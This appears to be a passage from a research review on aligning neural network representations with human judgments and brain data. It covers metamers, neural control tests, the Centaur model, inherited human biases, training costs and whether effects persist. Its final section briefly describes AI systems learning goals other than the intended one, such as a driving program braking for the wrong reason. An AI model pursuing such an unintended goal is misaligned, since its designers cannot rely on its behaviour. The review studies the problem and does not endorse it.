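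All of these metrics still depend on a fixed set of pictures, which may never test what a network discards. A stricter approach uses the network itself to generate the test. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather and colleagues adjusted an input until a network's activity at a chosen layer matched its activity for a real picture or sound. The adjusted input is called a metamer of the original, and all later layers respond identically to both. When the match was at a late layer, people often couldn't recognize the metamer. Metamers made from adversarially trained networks were easier to recognize. For the background-only network, an empty green field is a metamer of a cow on green, so a person looking at it can see that the network ignores the cow.

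Controversial stimuli are inputs designed to make two models disagree. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte gives the example of handwritten digits. People and models all classify normal digits almost perfectly, so these digits can't show which model works the way people do. Researchers instead create an ambiguous digit that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, and ask people what they see. Muttenthaler and colleagues used a milder form of this idea for AligNet by selecting the existing picture pairs on which it differed most from its control. This kind of test only compares the two models, so the winner may still match people poorly.

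Neuroscientists have needed such tests because their models began to get similar predictive scores. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues) found that nine architectures predicted activity in human inferior temporal (IT) cortex about equally well after training and fitting. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether equally good predictors could also control neurons. The researchers compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. For each recording site in a macaque's IT cortex, they fitted a weighted sum of each network's features to the site's responses to 800 photographs. Both networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to alter ten photographs in 11 steps meant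 to move the site's firing gradually from low to high, and showed the results to the monkey the next day.

In one monkey, the correlation between intended and actual firing was 0.855 for the adversarially trained network and 0.470 for the ordinary one. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The adversarially trained network seemed to alter the outlines of faces, whereas the ordinary one altered textures such as hair and fur. On controversial stimuli, only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the responses. These results come from five sites per monkey, so they are preliminary.

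The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (October 2026) extends the test to leading models of visual cortex. These models also appeared to predict responses equally well, but they differed when they had to generate images to control the neurons. Wang, Prince and colleagues add in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (2026) that the models that failed tended to change fine detail, which the neurons responded to less. Some of these models could still predict which of the other models' images would work.

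Their explanation is that some of a model's weights can be wrong with little effect on its predictions for natural images. Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse feature with variance 1, and a model gives that feature a weight of 1 but also gives a weight of 3 to a fine feature with variance 0.01. On natural images, the model's predictions still have a correlation of 0.96 with the neuron's responses, because the fine feature barely varies. But using the model to drive the neuron means changing the image in the direction of the weights, (1, 3), and most of that change is in the fine feature, which doesn't affect the neuron. The change has only 32% of the effect that a change of the same size would have if it were all in the coarse feature.

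The same thing could happen in brain-tuning, where an output head learns weights from natural material in this way. A control test would be a demanding check on a brain-tuned network, but it requires measuring the same brains again with new stimuli.

### Improvement on other human data

Defenders of alignment training can answer that optimized models also better match kinds of human data they weren't trained on. AligNet's student models, for instance, matched the separate Levels judgments better, and training on similarity judgments or EEG has brought networks closer to brain recordings not used in training.

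The improved predictions of someone else's brain activity are good evidence that training does more than exploit quirks of the score. Moving the representations of a few pictures to change CKA would be very unlikely to improve those predictions, so the networks must have learned something about how people see.

Matching human data on new pictures and across several measures is weaker evidence that a network doesn't rely on the background. If the animals in the new pictures also tend to stand on grass, a network that relies on grass can still match similarity judgments, EEG and fMRI. A match also doesn't show that the network uses what it has learned. The added direction for animal versus vehicle would improve predictions of human judgments and brain responses even if the output still depended on the background. Behaviour on pictures where the cues conflict is better evidence. Shao and colleagues'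 brain-guided networks pass a test of this sort, since they more often classified a llama covered in broccoli by its shape.

### A procedure for holding metrics out

A metric is a target if it influences any decision about the network, including which λ to use, which layer to choose or when to stop training. The steps below keep some evidence out of those decisions.

1. Before training, write down which metric goes into the loss, which ones will guide the choice of settings, and which will be computed only once, at the end. At least one of the final metrics should use a different human signal, and none should be guaranteed by the training metric, as CKA is by angular Procrustes.
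2. Hold out both people and stimuli. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes a form of cross-validation that fits a model on some stimuli and some subjects and tests it on other stimuli in other subjects. Holding out only one of the two leaves room for overfitting to the other.
3. List the likely shortcuts, such as background, colour and texture, and build a test set in which each varies independently of category. Check the network's answers on it as well as its similarities.
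4. Train control networks to the same schedule and give them every test. Compute the held-out metrics for several values of λ, on data kept separate from the final test. If the training score keeps rising with λ after the held-out metrics have levelled off or started to fall, the extra score is probably worthless, and the smaller λ is the better choice.
5. When all the settings are fixed, generate metamers from the finished network and stimuli on which it disagrees with its control, and show them to people who supplied none of the training data. These stimuli depend on the finished network, so nobody could have tuned it to them in advance.
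6. Replace any final metric that has been used to choose between methods. Once a research group keeps the method that does best on metamers, metamers have become a target too.

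## Human biases that come with human-like representations

Testing on new people and new pictures doesn't catch errors that most people share. If the people who supplied the training data make a certain mistake, those who supply the test data probably make it too, so a network that has copied the mistake scores better than one that hasn't.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its training data with a choice between two lotteries. One gives 4 points with 80% probability and nothing otherwise, and the other always gives 3 points. The first gives 3.2 points on average, but the participant chooses the sure 3. A model trained to match this choice has to assign the sure option a high probability, whether the participant was sensibly cautious or bad at arithmetic, because the loss is the same in both cases.

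More data doesn't help with this. Suppose a person's rating of how similar two things are is

h = t + b + e

where t is the rating that would serve the network's purpose best, b is a bias that everyone shares, and e is a random error that differs from person to person. With a squared-error loss, the network does best by producing the average rating, t + b. If b is 0.2 and e has a standard deviation of 0.3, the expected squared error of one rater is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13. For the average of 100 raters it is 0.2² + 0.3²/100 ≈ 0.041, nearly all of which comes from the bias. The noise ceiling doesn't reveal the problem either, because it depends only on how much people disagree. A shared bias that varies from pair to pair counts as signal and can even raise the ceiling.

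### Illusions, reasoning errors and stereotypes

Some shared biases are perceptual. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Training a network to match people's length judgments would lead it to represent the lines as unequal too.

Other human biases affect reasoning. One is the framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on how the same outcomes are worded. For example, many people prefer saving 200 of 600 patients for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving them all, but prefer the gamble when the certain option is described as 400 deaths. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) traces the effect to work by Kahneman and Tversky.

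Social stereotypes are harder to separate from knowledge. In *ALIGN*, a project comparing vision models with human social perception, Marín-Llobet (2026) counts recognizing a demographic category as competence, but over-generalizing traits to people in that category as a shared bias that he thinks nobody should try to maximize. A similarity rating can mix the two. If people rate two faces as alike partly because both look "trustworthy", the alignment loss also rewards the model for copying that impression.

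Ordinary training already produces some human biases. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, cite gender stereotypes in word representations learned from text, and commercial vision systems that failed disproportionately on darker-skinned and female faces. Language models reproduce some human reasoning errors but not others. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven ordinary language models, using scores that are positive when a model leans the same way as people. Anchoring, the pull of a number mentioned earlier, scored +0.163, but framing scored −0.336, the reverse of the human effect. Loss aversion was also reversed in all seven models, though results varied too much across the five test items to confirm this.

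Training on human choices could add a framing effect that ordinary training didn't produce. To find out, researchers have to measure the bias before and after alignment training. The most direct evidence of this kind concerns choices in psychology experiments. The main tests of AligNet covered recognition and similarity judgments, so they provide little evidence about stereotypes or illusions.

### Centaur

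Binz and colleagues collected 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, and wrote them out as text in a dataset called Psych-101. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and the preceding events in the experiment. They froze Llama's weights and trained added modules with 0.15% as many parameters. The resulting model, Centaur, was trained only to match people's choices, with no separate task loss.

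The table gives the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model assigned to the choice a person made, so lower is better. Psychologists designed the cognitive models for particular kinds of task. In the two-step task, people make two choices in a row, and the first affects which options come next.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
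| Two-step task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

For new participants, fine-tuning raised the typical probability of the right prediction from about 56% to 64%.

Centaur's errors resemble people's in some ways. In one study, people were worse at predicting the moves of an artificial player with matched statistics than those of human players. So was Centaur, with 35% accuracy for the artificial player and 64% for humans. The New York Times (2025) reports that it also tended to fail on the logic questions that people found hard. However, its scores on standard machine-learning benchmarks stayed about the same as Llama's. It seems to have learned to predict human errors in an experiment without becoming generally worse at finding right answers. A language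 model can keep these apart because the text indicates that it is dealing with a participant in an experiment, a cue that is missing for a vision network that uses one set of similarities for everything.

Binz and colleagues also tested whether Centaur's internal activity had moved closer to the brain's, using fMRI from 94 people doing the two-step task. Centaur's representations predicted brain activity better than Llama's in every layer they compared. With fMRI from people reading unrelated sentences, the gain in correlation was only 0.007 when pooled over layers (p = 0.045) and not significant in any single layer. The change was clearest on the two-step task, and Centaur had been trained on another version of that task. The study compared Centaur with Llama before fine-tuning and with an untrained network, so it can't separate the effect of training on human choices from the effect of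 training on the task. A better control would be to fine-tune Llama on the same experiments, but with choices made by a computer program.

### Copying the habit of repeating oneself

People's choices depend partly on their own previous choices, whatever the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu find that much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models comes from such patterns. Centaur beat those models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them on some tasks when it wasn't given the history of choices.

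Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks where Centaur does best. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to choose "J" every time, Centaur still predicted people better than the cognitive models on all four. When they removed everything except the choices, it still outperformed them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. The "J" test is weak evidence for this, since the recorded choices show that the participant isn't obeying the order, and a good predictor should account for that. Centaur does use the task description, since it did worse in every altered condition than with the original text.

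A model can do more harm by acting on a human habit than by predicting it. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) let Centaur choose for itself between two options, one rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 trials, the odds swapped. Centaur adapted to the swap less than Llama did, and in some runs it kept choosing the option that was now rarely rewarded. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, it also stuck to outdated rules substantially more often than people do.

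For example, if someone switches once in 100 trials, the rule "repeat the last choice" predicts 98 of the 99 later choices correctly, but a model that acts on this rule never switches. Training on human choices may therefore have turned a mild human tendency to repeat choices into a serious fault.

The evidence on this is mixed. In a task about when to explore, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored in a similar way. People explore more when they have more choices left, but Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not do so in the same task. Centaur could match people's average earnings while behaving differently over time, but the two findings on exploration conflict.

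Centaur also lacks some basic human limits. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025) describes tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues in which Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people commonly recall about seven. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock that shows the same time as an analogue one but works quite differently.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the brain data could match simply because people and model face the same task. Its experiment is less convincing. Ordinary language models that could look up information about the rewards scored 0.54 to 0.58 on the two-step task, close to Centaur's 0.51. But when the researchers withheld the current trial's reward, two of the models scored 0.669 and 0.688, little better than random guessing, which gives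 0.693.

Centaur's team does not seem to have published a formal reply to the critics. Binz told The New York Times that the model doesn't yet point to a new theory of the mind, but he hopes it can serve as a benchmark for such theories. In *Advancing Cognitive Science with LLMs*, Wulff and Mata (2025) accept that predictive success doesn't necessarily imply understanding. Wulff also co-authored the Centaur paper. These concessions concern explanation and don't settle why Centaur repeats itself.

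### Whose judgments the network copies

Even error-free human data reflects the people who supplied it. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 is strongly skewed toward people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries.

Culture and expertise can both affect the distinctions that alignment training is supposed to teach. In a 1972 study, Lian-Hwang Chiu asked children which two of three things went together. Given a cow, a chicken and grass, American children tended to pair the cow with the chicken, since both are animals, while Chinese children tended to pair it with the grass, which it eats. In 1981, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser found that physics novices sorted problems by surface features, such as whether they involved a ramp, while experts sorted them by the physical principle needed.

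Averaging over such groups can produce a target that matches nobody's judgments. Suppose half the judges rate the similarity of cow and chicken at 0.9 and of cow and grass at 0.2, while the other half rate them at 0.3 and 0.8. The averages are 0.6 and 0.5, which are nearly tied even though every judge had a clear preference. Soft labels like AligNet's keep some of this disagreement, but two confident groups that disagree can produce the same label as one undecided group.

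### Removing a bias from the signal

One remedy is to align only chosen dimensions. For example, a designer could take the dimensions fitted to the THINGS choices and leave out the unwanted ones when computing the target similarities. But the remaining dimensions may still carry the bias. If one of them has a correlation of 0.6 with a dropped dimension, the network can recover 36% of the dropped dimension's variance from it alone. Designers also have to identify the unwanted dimensions first, which is difficult when they share the bias.

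Giving more weight to judgments that people agree on reduces random error, but it also gives more weight to shared mistakes. For example, Kazeev and Phan note that the median respondent in high-income countries underestimates how many of the world's children are vaccinated. Kamp and colleagues' results on hate speech suggest that agreement is also a poor guide when the minority has noticed something the majority missed.

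Selecting expert judges helps where expertise can be clearly tested, as in diagnosis. But experts are scarce, and a single expert may not be enough, as with the radiologists' gaze in Kittisut and colleagues' study.

Designers can also ask for considered judgments instead of quick ones. Kazeev and Phan discuss asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. They call this a real but partial improvement, because the answers still depend on what people already think. More thought would probably reduce framing effects, since people can compare the two descriptions. It would help less with illusions, because the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

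### Filtering biases out or keeping them

Kazeev and Phan argue for filtering, in which developers train AI for competence within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt it to local values only inside those limits. They write that faithfully encoding every group's views doesn't abolish bias but only offers a choice of biases. They answer the objection that these limits are themselves Western by saying that each can be checked against something other than people's preferences, as accuracy can be checked against the facts. They are writing about values, but the same test works for some representations. For example, a ruler can show which of two lines is longer. There is no such check for whether a cow belongs with a chicken or with grass, so that choice has to depend on what the network is for.

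The argument for keeping some biases is that they are shortcuts that usually work. *CogBias* (2026) reports that instructing language models to avoid bias raised accuracy on framing questions by 6.6 percentage points but lowered it by 21.0 points on questions about hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. The paper suggests that the instructions may have interfered with valid rules of thumb. However, this result comes from prompting rather than training, and the models may simply have overcorrected.

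In a clearer example, from an experiment that Binz and colleagues reanalysed, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts, who were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. A mixture of two crude rules, counting the positive ratings and following the best expert, fitted their choices better than a full weighted sum did. If the experts err independently, the ideal weights are the logarithms of their odds of being right, which are about 2.2, 1.4, 0.8 and 0.4. When the best expert favours one product and the second and fourth favour the other, the best expert's product is the better choice, by 2.2 to 1.8, but counting picks the other one. If all three of the others disagree with the best expert, their product is better, by 2.6 to 2.2, and following the best expert is wrong. A suitable mixture of the two rules gets both cases right.

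A network could learn that mixture from people and choose well with little data of its own. But it can also compute the weighted sum directly, because it doesn't share the limits on memory and attention that lead people to use crude rules. The argument for keeping a bias is therefore strongest when the bias reflects something about the world, such as shape being a better guide than texture to what an object is, and weakest when the bias only saves mental effort.

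## What the training costs and whether its effects last

Alignment training can make a network lose abilities it already had, as well as copy human errors. The naive transform of CLIP is an extreme case, but gentler methods also cause losses.

### Gains on some tasks, losses on others

Sundaram and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, compared six vision models before and after alignment training on a wide range of tasks. They used NIGHTS, a set of about 20,000 triplets of computer-generated pictures. Each triplet has a reference picture and two variations that show roughly the same thing but differ in pose, layout, colour or number of objects. Between six and ten people judged each triplet, and the set includes only triplets on which they all agreed. The loss is

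loss = max(0, 0.05 − (distance to the rejected variation − distance to the chosen one))

The triplet loss reaches zero once the chosen variation is closer to the reference than the other variation by 0.05, so a triplet that the network already gets clearly right no longer affects training.

The table shows three of the results. The first task is to match a customer's photograph of a garment to a shop's picture of it, and the second is to count objects in simple scenes. The last column averages accuracy over seven sets of natural photographs. The ensemble combines features from DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP.

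| Model | Garment found at first try | Average counting error | Classifying natural photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO | 8.0% → 11.7% | 1.25 → 1.08 | 84.6% → 82.0% |
| DINOv2 | 6.0% → 9.0% | 1.18 → 0.84 | 86.6% → 84.6% |
| CLIP | 4.6% → 8.6% | 1.09 → 0.81 | 82.5% → 82.0% |
| OpenCLIP | 14.9% → 16.9% | 0.97 → 0.80 | 86.3% → 82.0% |
| SynCLR | 4.9% → 8.4% | 1.05 → 0.98 | 82.8% → 82.2% |
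| Ensemble | 13.5% → 23.4% | 1.10 → 0.83 | 89.4% → 88.1% |

On average, every model got better at estimating depth and outlining objects, and worse at classification. The training improved 27 of the 36 depth results and 16 of the 20 outlining results. The averages understate the usual loss in classification. Accuracy fell in 35 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, and five of the seven gains were on one dataset, where SynCLR improved by 14.7 points.

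The effects depend heavily on the type of judgment. When Sundaram and colleagues repeated the training with the same number of triplets from THINGS, counting and garment matching got worse overall. Triplets built from ImageNet's category labels had little effect. A stricter control would keep the NIGHTS pictures and change only the answers, because the pictures in a NIGHTS triplet often differ in the number of objects and might teach counting whatever the answers are.

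Training for too long can also reduce the gains. Garment matching improved quickly at first, then declined after about 1,000 steps, which is little more than one pass through the training data at 16 triplets per step. It still stayed above its starting level.

### Why distinctions get lost

Fine-tuning doesn't add units to a network, so making some distinctions more prominent tends to make others less prominent. With cosine similarity the trade-off is exact, because this measure depends only on the relative sizes of a representation's features.

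Suppose a representation has length 1, with half of its squared length in a feature for "dog" and half in a feature for breed, which is positive for terriers and negative for spaniels. If the human judgments rarely depend on breed, training might raise the first share to 0.9 and cut the second to 0.1. The breed feature then shrinks from ±0.71 to ±0.32. If pose, lighting and so on add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a classifier that uses the sign of this feature will now get 26% of the pictures wrong, up from 8%. (If the noise shrank in proportion, the classifier would do as well as before.)

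There are several ways to limit the damage. Low-rank updates, known as LoRA, leave each weight matrix W frozen and add the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + BA

For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, a rank-16 LoRA update has 24,576 adjustable numbers instead of 589,824. It can change the layer's output in at most 16 directions, but the changes in those directions can still be large. Sundaram and colleagues used rank-16 updates throughout, so LoRA did not prevent the losses in the table. AligNet instead penalizes distance from the starting weights.

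Designers can also mix in data from the original task. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) alternated batches of brain recordings with batches of ImageNet pictures. A small vision transformer's ImageNet accuracy still fell from 78.3% to 76.9%, while its average correlation with brain responses, scaled so that 1 is the noise ceiling, rose only from 0.529 to 0.535. LoRA improved brain prediction about 70% as much as full fine-tuning did.

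Training too aggressively can be counterproductive. When Gokce and colleagues used 50 times the learning rate for five times as long, the average correlation fell by 0.058. It fell by 0.16 on the dataset used for tuning, so the network became much worse at what it was being trained to do. Likewise, only a narrow range of λ was useful in GazeAct.

Language models may lose less. In Merlin and Toneva's experiments, brain-tuned language models did better on language tests than the control models in every setting. This may be because brain activity during reading reflects many of the distinctions needed for those tests, whereas judgments about pose and layout don't help a model tell breeds apart.

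### Whether larger models still need it

Early results in vision suggested that models do not become human-like just by getting larger. If they did, there would be little reason to accept the drawbacks of this training. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' 2022 comparison, larger ImageNet models were not consistently closer to human similarity judgments. Models trained on captions or on larger and more varied datasets were closer, but among the caption-trained models, the more accurate ones agreed less with people. The researchers concluded that scale alone was unlikely to be enough.

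In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested 135 networks on recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two monkeys. As accuracy on ImageNet rose, the networks became worse at predicting the neurons' responses. One network with 84.9% accuracy predicted them no better than another with 74.3%, and the most accurate networks responded strongly to backgrounds. Predictions did not improve with more internet data, training without labels, or training for adversarial robustness. Six networks trained with the neural harmonizer, which uses human importance maps, predicted the responses better than any of the others. But each monkey saw only 14 pictures, from many positions, and the recordings came from areas chosen for their response to faces.

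Gokce and colleagues compared over 600 models with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. For every kind of recording, brain alignment improved with more pretraining and then levelled off. Adding training data helped more than adding parameters. Architectures differed considerably when data was scarce but ended up at similar levels of alignment.

More accurate models also predicted the brain better, though the gains shrank as accuracy rose. Even among models with at least 40% accuracy on ImageNet, the correlation between accuracy and brain alignment was 0.67. This conflicts with the decline that Linsley and colleagues found, perhaps because the two studies used different models and recordings. The broader evidence favours a plateau over a decline.

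Tuning the pretrained transformer on brain recordings improved its scores, and the benefit was still growing with the largest datasets available. The improvement usually carried over to other recordings, and shuffling the recordings lowered the scores. The recordings therefore provide useful information that pretraining doesn't. But the improvement was only 0.006, about 1% of the gap between the pretrained transformer and the noise ceiling.

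Part of that gap comes from the readout, which maps the network's features to each person's brain responses. Gokce and colleagues found that the score depended most on how much data they used to fit the readout. Replacing the usual linear readout with one that shares information between people raised the average score over six datasets from 0.516 to 0.527 without changing the network. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) reports a result more favourable to tuning. A model tuned with LoRA predicted brain responses better with half the data (a correlation of 0.105) than a frozen model did with all of it (0.091).

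For language models, scale seems to help more. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 open models which of two objects was more similar to a third, and compared the resulting similarity structure with people's. Larger models were closer to people (r = 0.45), as were those trained on more text (r = 0.33), but neither effect was significant once the researchers accounted for other differences between the models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was less human-like by this measure than some open models with much lower benchmark scores.

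### What later training does

Developers usually train a model in more than one round. If a later round omits the alignment loss, the structure that loss produced lasts only if the new task requires it or the new training does not change the relevant weights.

The second possibility depends on the learning rate and how long the network trains. A common setting called weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − (learning rate × decay rate) at each step, so weights shrink unless training on the new task builds them back up. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay rate of 0.05, the values Gokce and colleagues used, a weight that the new task doesn't use keeps 95% of its size after 100,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.001, it keeps less than 1%. Brief fine-tuning could therefore leave the human-like structure mostly intact, while a long second round of training could erase it.

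The most direct evidence on whether the effects last comes from Sarch and colleagues' work on gaze. After reinforcement learning without gaze, their gaze-trained model still matched human fixations more closely (its lead was 0.13 bits per fixation before and 0.16 after), but it lost its small lead in accuracy. However, the closer match lasted under a reward that did not discourage looking where people look.

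In *Beginning with You*, a vision study, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) first trained the image half of a CLIP model from random weights on the human data in NIGHTS. They then trained the whole model on 15 million captioned pictures without the alignment loss. The model classified 18.9% of ImageNet pictures correctly without any training on ImageNet's labels, compared with 15.1% for a model that skipped the first stage. It also did better on 23 of 29 classification datasets.

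The first stage clearly had a lasting effect, but that effect may not be human-likeness. The benchmarks cover classification and retrieval, so they can't show whether the final model still agrees with people's similarity judgments. Starting from weights trained on any sensible task might also beat starting from random ones, and a control trained on shuffled NIGHTS answers would test this. Hu and colleagues note that an unusually lucky or unlucky random start can change ImageNet accuracy by several points, about the size of their gain.

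Other researchers have compared language models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The results conflict:

- Gao, Ma and colleagues, in *Scaling, but not instruction tuning, increases large language models' alignment*, found that larger models matched brain activity during language processing better, but that instruction tuning did not improve the match.
- *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that instruction tuning improved brain alignment in a model that handles video as well as text.
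- In Studdiford and colleagues' comparison, instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of agreement with human similarity judgments. In the few model families with intermediate versions available, imitating good answers and learning from human preferences both raised agreement, while reinforcement learning on checkable answers had a smaller effect.

The last result may partly reflect how the researchers measured similarity. They asked the models questions, so a model that became better at following instructions could give more sensible answers without any change in its representations.

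*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) gives some reason for caution about heavier fine-tuning. It fine-tuned language models into six kinds of specialist and compared each with the brain system for the same ability. The further apart fine-tuning pushed the specialists' predictions of brain activity, the worse the specialists matched those systems.

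None of these language models had been through alignment training first. They show that ordinary later training needn't destroy the human-likeness a model picks up from its data. Later training on the same kind of data may keep reinforcing that human-likeness, so structure that came from a separate loss could be more fragile.

Nobody seems to have published the direct test for similarity judgments or brain recordings. It would start with two networks, one aligned with the human signal and the other with a control such as AligNet's unfitted teacher. Both would then train on the same new task with the alignment loss removed, and researchers would measure them at intervals. The share of the human effect that remains after t steps is

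retention(t) = [A_human(t) − A_control(t)] / [A_human(0) − A_control(0)]

where A is the score on human judgments that neither network trained on. AligNet's ViT-B, for example, starts at 67.7% on coarse triplets and its control at 56.2%, a gap of 11.5 points. If later training brought them to 62% and 57%, retention would be 5/11.5, or 43%.

The researchers should compute the same share for robustness, such as accuracy when backgrounds change. If robustness fell along with agreement, that would suggest the two are connected. If robustness lasted after agreement had gone, it must by then depend on something else. The new task should also come in two versions, one neutral and one in which a shortcut such as background predicts the labels. In the second version, the network can reduce its training error by relying on the shortcut instead of what it learned from people.

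### What the data costs

Computing is a minor expense. Hu and colleagues needed about 3 hours of processor time for the human data and about 3,800 for the captioned pictures. Most of the cost is in collecting the human data. The table estimates how much time people spent on some of the datasets, assuming five seconds per similarity judgment.

| Human signal | Amount | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Odd-one-out choices (THINGS) | 4.7 million | 6,500 hours |
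| Choices between two variations (NIGHTS) | 20,000 triplets, 6 to 10 people each | 170 to 280 hours |
| Importance maps (ClickMe) | 472,946 maps, at most 7 seconds each | Up to 920 hours |
| Rationales for reviews | 1,000, at 110 seconds each | 31 hours |
| fMRI during stories (Moussa and colleagues, 2024) | 8 people, 6.4 hours each | 51 scanner hours |

At $12 an hour, the THINGS choices would cost about $78,000. If a scanner costs $600 an hour, the fMRI recordings would cost about $31,000, before paying anyone to run the experiment or process the data. Brain data is therefore not prohibitively expensive, but it covers only a few people. Gaze data can be cheap to collect when people are already doing the task, as in GazeAct, where operators had to demonstrate 12,000 movements even without an eye tracker.

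A new project may not need millions of judgments. Studdiford and colleagues use a known result that placing n items in d dimensions takes at least about n × d × log₂ n triplet judgments. For their 128 objects and 30 dimensions, the minimum is about 26,900 judgments, or 37 hours of one person's time. For all 1,854 THINGS objects, it would be about 600,000. The minimum grows only slightly faster than the number of items, although more judgments are needed when people disagree.

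Synthetic labels from a teacher model reduce the amount of human work needed. People would need about 13,900 hours to judge AligNet's ten million triplets, while the teacher only had to process 1.3 million pictures once. The amount of human data stays fixed, and each further label takes almost no extra work. The stand-in networks that predict brain responses save scanner time in the same way.

But a teacher model can't supply information about people that it never received. If no human judgments distinguish two breeds of dog, ten million synthetic labels will only repeat how the teacher already represented them. Checking the result also takes new human data. For Levels, 473 people made about 156,000 judgments, which would take roughly 220 hours at the same rate.

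## Experiments on whether human-like representations change the learned goal

The cost of human data would be easier to justify if training on it made an AI system more likely to pursue the goal its designers intended. Most published gains are in recognition, and a driving program could get better at recognizing traffic lights while still braking for the wrong reason. A few experiments study values, goals or policies (the rules by which an agent chooses its actions), but most of them don't measure the goal the system learned.

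### The proposal to train on brain data

In their 2024 roadmap, Mineault and colleagues argue for using brain data. Behaviour shows what someone decided but not how, so a system can imitate it through a shortcut and then fail badly in new conditions. Brain recordings reflect part of how a decision is made. They expect training on these recordings to help most where people find it hard to label or explain the right answer, as in moral judgment, and where the target is a hidden state such as intent or malice. One of their suggestions is a language model that predicts a person's brain activity during difficult reasoning and then bases its text on that prediction. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain", in which brain activity supplies part of the reward.

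In 2024, Mineault and colleagues knew of no clear demonstration that fine-tuning on brain data helps in a way directly relevant to safety. They also think brain data must either reveal something that behaviour can't or give more information for the money. That standard is hard to meet. They cite an estimate that many kinds of behaviour convey up to 10 bits per second, while the best fMRI result in their survey is about 7.

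A higher score in changed conditions wouldn't show that training toward human-like representations had changed an agent's goal, since better perception or steadier control can also raise the score. To test the goal, an experiment needs situations where the possible goals require different actions, as they do when the coin in CoinRun is moved.

### Moral judgments and human values

The most direct attempt to carry out the brain-data proposal had a null result. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on fMRI recordings, on the ETHICS set of moral questions, or on both. The recordings were of people who read short scenarios and rated how moral the actions in them were.

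Adding the brain data did not consistently improve accuracy on the ETHICS questions. RoBERTa's average accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.6%, while DeBERTa's fell from 64.1% to 52.9%. These averages are very uncertain because some settings had only three or four runs, and accuracy within a setting could range from about 50% to 90%.

The training also failed to make the models more brain-like. DeBERTa's correlation with held-out brain activity rose only from 0.271 to 0.273, and BERT's and RoBERTa's fell slightly. The experiment therefore can't show whether more brain-like models would make better moral judgments. Even a clear success would not have shown that the models would act morally, because a model can answer moral questions correctly without acting on its answers.

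In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) got more positive results by giving agents fixed similarities between actions instead of training them to match people's. They wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper", and asked people to rate how similar each pair was. Other people scored each action from 0 to 100 on morality and nine other qualities, including honesty, fairness and loyalty.

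An agent then learned one of these qualities by trial and error. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose from ten actions and received roughly the human score as its reward. It could try only 25 of the 50 actions in this phase. Afterwards it chose among the other 25 without further learning, so it could judge them only by their similarity to actions it had tried.

For example, suppose the agent has learned that stealing the quarter scores 10 and asking a police officer for directions scores 80. It must now score refusing to pay for a taxi ride. If refusing to pay has a similarity of 0.8 to the theft and 0.2 to asking for directions, and those two are unrelated, the agent predicts 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 80 = 24. An agent that compares only the length of the descriptions would rate refusing to pay (55 characters) as more similar to asking for directions (50) than to the theft (38). If those similarities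 were 0.7 for asking for directions and 0.3 for the theft, it would predict 59 and might well refuse to pay.

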